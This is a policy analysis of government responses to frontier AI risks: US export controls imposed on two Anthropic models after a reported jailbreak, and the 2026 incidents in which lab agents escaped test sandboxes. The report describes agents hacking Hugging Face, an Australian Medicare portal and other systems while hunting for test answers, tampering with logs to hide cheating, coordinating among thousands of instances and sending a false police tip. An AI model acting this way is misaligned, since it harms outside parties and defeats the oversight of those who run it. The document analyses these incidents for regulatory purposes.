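The export-control power is as quick to use as the one TSA used on pipelines, but it fit this case much less well. A chip sale involves a shipment to a buyer, whereas Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's servers while users send it questions and receive answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether that exchange counts as an export.

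Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, which usually means the person receives something like source code. A Fable user never sees the code or the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

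The department could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat handing over that version as a deemed export. If that risk is acceptable under the regulations, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every conversation with a model a deemed export.

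The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but his letter covered people from every country.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which lawmakers would hardly have needed if existing law clearly covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the government dropped the controls a week later, which left a judge less reason to settle the question.

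### What prompted the letter

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

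The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

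Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. When the company later tested other models, several weaker ones, including an OpenAI model and a Chinese one, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

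Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, so others could repeat the work, and the government published no evidence of its own. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from an attacker who could use the other models. Officials might still have reasonably feared that a three-day-old product with one gap had others. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

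*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may have been another reason for the letter. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. That fear would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

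### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI evidently disagreed with another part of the same department about the old safeguards.

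In his final letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on releases, including those of future models. The terms, reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, are broad, and the published extracts include no consequences for breaking them.

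### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

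*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that this is licensing. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government decides which models count as dangerous, helps choose who gets them early, and has shown what can happen to a company that refuses a request. Other developers can learn from that example, and on this reading OpenAI did.

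The order also gives companies reasons to take part. As *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out, the test is classified, so a company must take part to find out whether its model is covered. A company that stays out also loses its say over which partners get early access.

The administration responds that developers may decline the review and that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

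That last point suggests that officials were not building a general licensing system, but it also strengthens the suspicion that they had singled out Anthropic. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute about limits on military use of its models. When the letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and said it showed why the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

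The administration's answer describes the law correctly, but it is much less convincing about the choice a company faces, because Anthropic reportedly declined a request and lost its two newest models within days. OpenAI's decision is only one case, and the company might have agreed to a limited launch anyway, but Altman announced the decision as "bad news", which suggests that the company did not choose freely.

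Calling the arrangement a licence also makes it sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, expect a decision and appeal it. The administration finished its framework in early August, and companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on the 4th, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the text, although the order made only the test and threshold classified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the text was still unpublished in mid-October.

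Some secrecy is reasonable. The design basis threat for nuclear plants, for example, is partly secret and partly public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI. Officials would keep their tests classified but publish a simple measure, such as computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export rules on encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length.

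The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

Anthropic does not oppose government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to write the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

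### Control over users and protection of weights

The June letter restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models but did not require the company to improve the security of their weights. While the models were offline, the weights stayed on the same servers behind the same defences, so the export licence requirement did not make them harder to steal.

The settlement did little to change this. When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments, covering early access for the government, information about jailbreaks, joint research and a common industry standard. None of them mentions protecting weights. The industry standard is supposed to cover "security and evaluation", so it could eventually include weight protection, but Anthropic described it as voluntary.

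One aim of the order is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not require laboratories to do so. The protections it requires against hackers and disloyal insiders cover only the access that companies give the government, not the laboratories themselves. These protections matter because each additional organisation with access to a model is another place from which someone might steal it. The NSA's test measures a model's hacking ability and does not assess how well its developer guards it.

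Cutting off users does offer some protection against distillation, though it also gives thieves more reason to go after the weights.

Export law could do more if officials applied it to model weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself and giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably counts as a release. The Commerce Department could then refuse a licence to a laboratory with poor defences, or grant one only if the laboratory improves them. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 would have worked partly this way.

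A rule of that kind would sort people by citizenship, a crude guide to who might steal. It would not cover American employees, whom a foreign government can also bribe, and it could shut out foreign researchers whom the laboratories need, including some who work on security. It also would not apply to a laboratory that kept its weights in the country and gave only Americans access, even if its security was poor.

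Neither measure dealt with containment. The review procedure starts when a developer plans to share a model with partners, so a model that the company only tests internally can stay outside it. Section 4 of the order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers. The main computer crime law it cites generally requires intent, so that law is poorly suited to cases where a laboratory's agent escapes by accident.

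## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the governments' responses

Five weeks after President Trump signed the June order, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. Governments opened inquiries, California sued OpenAI, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But by 3 December, 140 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, none of these governments appears to have adopted a new binding rule on how laboratories must contain their agents.

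### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. It suspected an AI agent acting on its own, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards because the test was supposed to run in a sealed environment, or sandbox.

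Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days. The agents seem to have been looking for the test's answers instead of solving its problems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

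The number of agents was more alarming than the damage. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

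This was a moderate incident: both companies confirmed it, an outside company suffered a real intrusion, and nobody was hurt.

### How late the other disclosures came

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, in one case about three months earlier. It later reported a fourth case. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

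Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Irregular, a security start-up, had run the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google. A regulator that examined each laboratory separately could easily miss a weakness that several shared through the same contractor.

Australia waited longer than Hugging Face to hear from OpenAI. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it e-mailed a publicly available address. It said the agent had not reached personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese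 announced the breach two weeks later, on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra.

Several other disclosures concerned events that did little or no harm, and none of these would count as a moderate incident. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which ended up marked as spam. OpenAI's agents took publicly available information from the websites of two federal agencies. Transluce, a research group, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

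The full number of incidents is unknown. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by mid-November. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

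Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the agency that runs Australia's Medicare did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from laboratories that read their own logs and reported what they found.

### The responses in order

The table counts days from 16 July. It lists subpoenas as inquiries because they compel a company to answer questions but not to improve its security.

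| Date in 2026 | Day | Action | Kind | Under way before 16 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 19 | Companies agree to the White House's framework for reviewing models | Voluntary commitment | Yes, Trump ordered it in June |
| 24 August | 39 | EU asks developers about their security | Inquiry | The powers were already scheduled |
| Early September | about 50 | Senator Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Inquiry | No |
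| September | by 76 | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Inquiry | No |
| By 18 September | by 64 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Statutes on auditors, with no new security standard for laboratories | Yes, as bills |
| 18 September | 64 | California's governor orders recommendations | Inquiry | No |
| 29 September | 75 | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | No |
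| 30 September | 76 | Senate hearing | Inquiry | No |
| 30 September | 76 | Federal Trade Commission confirms its probe | Inquiry | Yes, according to an unnamed source |
| 4 October | 80 | Trump creates a task force | Inquiry | No |
| 6 October | 82 | Australian parliamentary hearing | Inquiry | The government had already announced an AI office |
| Mid-October | about 90 | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Part of the earlier probe |
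| 16 November | 123 | California sues OpenAI | Enforcement of existing law | No |
| 18 November | 125 | California's governor presents his framework | Proposal | No |
| 3 December | 140 | Companies accept dates for carrying out the Accord | Voluntary commitment | No |

The first entry is weak evidence of how fast Washington reacted, because Trump's June order had already set a deadline of 1 August for the framework, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. California legislators had also introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, so the incidents may have helped the bills become law but cannot explain why they were introduced.

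### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

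1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

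The first layer responds directly to the summer's break-ins. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. It also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

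The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The technical controls may take longer. The companies only have to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December, according to a fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet.

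These dates let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. The auditor's quality will be harder to judge, because each company chooses its own auditor and also sets the internal standards. Rif Saurous of METR, which itself evaluates models for laboratories, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they keep getting work.

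### The task force's demand for reports

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, just after the Accord's last deadline. It will also look at how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better using existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

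The task force took a firmer position later that month, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The task force told Axios that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of this demand did not specify how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions companies might face. Without a legal basis or a penalty, the demand is not a binding rule, but a company that depends on federal goodwill may well obey it. After the export controls on Anthropic in June, a laboratory would have reason to take the demand seriously.

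Clayton seems to accept that more may be needed. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said on 17 October that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had questioned Meta about the Llama leak in 2023, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. The homeland security subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify.

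Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, called the incidents "our warning shots". He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development and closer monitoring, and urged laboratories to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. That may already be getting harder. He said researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in language that people could not fully understand. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents would never become public. The hearing produced a good deal of evidence, but a subcommittee can't order a laboratory to change anything, and Congress had not passed any of the pending bills.

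The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal consumer protection law, confirmed on the day of the hearing that it was investigating AI companies. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the agency took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency launched the probe "this summer". Both accounts can be true if the FTC began in June or early July, so the break-ins probably sped up or widened an existing inquiry.

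In mid-October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the probe, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

### California's laws, lawsuit and framework

California has done more than any other government to turn the incidents into binding rules, but most of its measures so far concern auditors or still need a vote.

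SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither will have much effect soon. State officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the assessors and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The laws should make it easier to require audits later, because the state will already have a way to decide who is qualified to do them.

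On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes within two months. He asked about placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, an emergency shutdown mechanism and a wider duty to report incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas were in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. SB 53, California's 2025 law, defines a reportable incident too narrowly to cover most of the summer's break-ins.

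The agencies' report, published on 16 November and presented by Newsom two days later, is much more ambitious than SB 53. The state would set minimum safety and security standards, and licensed verifiers would test companies against them both during training and after release. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that the state might assign auditors so that laboratories could not choose their own. Assigning auditors would deal with the pressure Saurous described. The state could also cap the use of AI to design new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

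The most contentious proposal would let officials order a company to shut down a model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that works. The order would apply at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes that all of this needs the legislature's approval. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will be governor when most of those bills come to a vote.

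California Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without new legislation. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and had served a subpoena by 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general was leading 15 states, including Texas and Utah, in a separate request for information from OpenAI.

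On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of misleading the public about its precautions. One allegation is that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but other laboratories' failures do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

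### Europe's questions and Australia's hearing

The European Commission was the first authority to use binding legal powers over AI laboratories after the break-ins. It asked developers how they protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also sent requests about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies.

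Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th.

The Commission had known for two years when it would receive those powers, so it may have planned to send requests that summer anyway. It could send them without first showing that a laboratory had harmed anyone, and a company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine.

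Australia had no comparable law for AI laboratories. Its parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October, 12 days after Albanese announced the Medicare breach. Kwon flew in to apologise. He said OpenAI had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now notified victims even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that, the week before, the company had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

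The government set up a task force on the breaches and was considering whether to require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. Kwon supported the requirement because it would create "clear expectations". A company may reasonably prefer one legal deadline to deciding during an incident whom to tell and when. His support also weakens the argument that a reporting rule would burden the industry too much, though he may have been more willing to offer it while apologising.

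### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors could almost certainly have charged them with a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing a confession.

Intent would be difficult to prove. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had set up a test that was supposed to be sealed, and nobody there appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

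Lawyers disagree about how long this defence will last. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, who would not look to the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks only the first company could plausibly say it did not know its models might do this. He argues that after a second or third incident, the next one is at least "knowing".

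Kajunju's argument would work better for negligence than for a crime. A company that knows sandboxes sometimes fail is on notice to build better ones, but it does not know that a particular agent is inside a particular stranger's network. The criminal case would be stronger if staff saw an alert and let the agent continue. On 20 September, two hours passed before staff stepped in, but it is unclear whether anyone had seen the warning during that time.

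### Consumer law and civil liability

Consumer law does not require criminal intent, but lawmakers designed it for a different kind of harm. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, such as false claims about a product, and unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test, and Hugging Face's own customers lost little. To call the break-in unfair, the FTC would have to argue that this limited harm was substantial, or rely on the risk of greater harm.

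Deception may be easier to prove, because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls. But a deception case punishes a company for failing to keep its promises, so a laboratory could avoid one by promising less. The state laws on published safety plans have the same weakness.

The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually negotiates a settlement that places the company under an order, which may last 20 years, and it can seek fines if the company violates the order. In past data-security cases, such orders have required a security programme and regular outside assessments. A settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore bind that laboratory without a new statute, but it would not bind the laboratory's competitors.

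California's suit has similar limits. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities under the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the $500,000-plus that OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its records for further incidents. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently.

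The suit's more important claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court stop conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a judge with no particular expertise in AI would have to decide what a safe test looks like. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had asked another California court on 29 September to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

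Hawley prefers a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it". This is strict liability, which would apply regardless of what a company knew or how careful it had been. But when the damage is small, as it was at Hugging Face, the company would owe little. Ohm suggested strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, none of which the summer's known break-ins caused. Liability would give laboratories a reason to prevent a disaster that they expected to survive and pay for, but a duty to report and fix weaknesses would probably matter more for incidents like those of 2026.

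### The case against binding rules, and its critics

Administration officials accept that the laboratories bear some responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said much the same and objects to treating the models as people. They disagree with their critics mainly about whether the government needs new rules to hold companies responsible.

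The administration thinks it can wait. Trump wrote in September that he would "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". He and his allies also think rules might cause the United States to lose an AI race with China. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if America paused, China would not. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had tried to save the chemical plant programme, shared some of that concern.

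Critics of this position include officials of both parties. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in September asking for immediate regulation. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate with his own reasons to contrast himself with Trump, accused him of leaving regulation "up to the companies themselves". Trump also signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, so the administration resists rules from the states as well as from Congress.

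Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. That is plausible, but Beijing could control agents strictly at home while still letting its laboratories develop models quickly.

Competition is a stronger argument against a pause than against containment rules. A pause stops the work, whereas reporting a break-in within 48 hours takes a laboratory little time, and even requiring a tested sandbox delays only part of its research. Companies have also suffered delays because they lacked better controls. OpenAI, for example, held back a new model in September because of unauthorised behaviour. The administration has a stronger argument when it says that officials do not yet know which technical measures work, and TSA's second pipeline directive shows the risk of prescribing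 them too early. But that is a reason to require reports first, as TSA did, and the government does not yet have a reporting requirement it can enforce.

Public opinion gives the critics some support. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that it stays under human control. Respondents did not have to weigh these concerns against the risk of falling behind China.

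### Agent behaviour and the theft of weights

The governments' responses deal mostly with what a laboratory's agents do to outsiders. The Accord covers dangerous abilities and hacking by models, but neither its four layers nor the published milestones mention the theft of model weights. The FTC and the Australian parliament concentrated on incidents that had already affected outsiders, and California's lawsuit is about the control of tests.

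The EU's requests come closest to covering theft, because "physical" and "human" risks would include intruders and disloyal employees. California's proposed security standards could also cover theft if legislators adopt them and officials write them to do so. In its 26 August account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went further on its own, listing tighter controls over model weights among its improvements, along with more isolated sandboxes and less internet access.

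Some measures help both to contain agents and to prevent the theft of model weights. If a test environment has no route to the internet, an agent cannot use it to attack outside systems, and a thief who gets in will find it harder to send files out. But a sandbox does not stop an employee with authorized access to the weights from stealing them for a bribe. An auditor hired under the Accord could truthfully report that a company's controls on its agents work, even if a foreign intelligence service had already copied the model.

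The administration's concern about China ought to make theft a priority, since stealing a leading model would be the quickest way for a rival to catch up. Officials discussed security with the companies on 3 December, but according to CNA the White House statement addressed only the recent discoveries about encryption. The next day, the Financial Times published its report on the weak protection of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

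## What decided how fast and in what form the rules came

Washington regulated pipelines in three weeks and chemical plants in five and a half years, and no single factor explains the difference. The quickest rules followed publicly known incidents, and in each case either an agency could issue the rule itself or Congress was about to pass a larger bill that could include it. The number of people hurt mattered less than one might expect.

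The AI break-ins of 2026 were public, but no American agency had clear authority over how laboratories contain their agents. By early December, Congress had not put a containment rule into any bill that was sure to pass.

### The cases side by side

Times in the table run to the day a government issued the rule. Companies often had months or years after that to comply.

| Incident | Public disclosure | First binding rule | Time from incident / from disclosure | Powers held beforehand | Form of rule | Did it last? |
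|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island intrusion, 7 February 1993 | Same day | Vehicle rule, 1 August 1994 | 18 months / 18 months | Licensing | Regulation for licence holders | Yes |
| Plague bacteria by mail, May 1995 | Same month | Transfer rule, 24 October 1996 | 17 months / 17 months | Broad health powers, unused | Registration and checks on buyers | Yes, and Congress widened it in 2002 |
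| Suspected W-88 warhead theft, known to officials from 1995 | 6 March 1999 | Defence act, 5 October 1999 | About 4 years / 7 months | Ownership of the laboratories | New agency, fines for contractors | Yes |
| September 11, 2001: nuclear plants | Same day | Orders, February 2002 | 5 months / 5 months | Licensing | Orders to licence holders | Yes, later as regulations |
| September 11, 2001: chemical plants | Same day | Interim final rule, 9 April 2007 | 5 years 7 months / same | None that officials trusted | Performance standards | No, lapsed in July 2023 |
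| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | 4 October 2001 | PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | About 5 weeks / 22 days | Control of transfers only | Criminal ban on some possession | Yes |
| F-35 data theft, before April 2009 | April 2009 | Contract clause, November 2013 | Over 4½ years / 4½ years | The buyer's own contracts | Contract term | Yes, but without the outside checks added later |
| Metcalf shooting, April 2013 | 4 February 2014 (national story) | Grid standard, 20 November 2014 | 19 months / 9½ months | Power to order standards | Standard drafted by industry | Yes |
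| Equifax breach, May to July 2017 | 7 September 2017 | No federal security statute | None | Partial | None | Not applicable |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Within a day | Directive, 27 May 2021 | 20 days / 20 days | Emergency directives | Temporary directive | Yes, through renewals |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 or earlier | Autumn 2024 | Ruling, 16 January 2025 | Unknown / under 4 months | A disputed reading of a 1994 law | Ruling on an old statute | No, withdrawn in November 2025 |
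| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | None by 4 December 2026 | 148 days so far / 141 days so far | EU AI Act; general US laws | None | Not applicable |

Colonial shut its pipeline on 7 May 2021, and TSA announced its directive 20 days later. The directive took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the shutdown. Counting from the hackers' first login on 29 April adds eight days.

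The rule for chemical plants came on 9 April 2007, 2,036 days after 11 September 2001. President Bush signed section 550, which gave DHS its authority, on day 1,849, and DHS then took 187 days to write the rule. About nine-tenths of the delay therefore came before DHS had that authority.

TSA could skip that stage because Congress had given it emergency powers in November 2001. Both programmes rest on laws passed in response to the September 11 attacks, but Congress took two months to legislate for transport and five years for chemicals.

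### Severity and visible disruption

The severity of an incident did not decide how soon rules came or whether they were binding. The Harris and Three Mile Island cases hurt no one, but each produced a binding rule within a year and a half. Severe events have also produced weak responses. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, according to Mitch and colleagues, and Congress did not make such measures mandatory until 2005.

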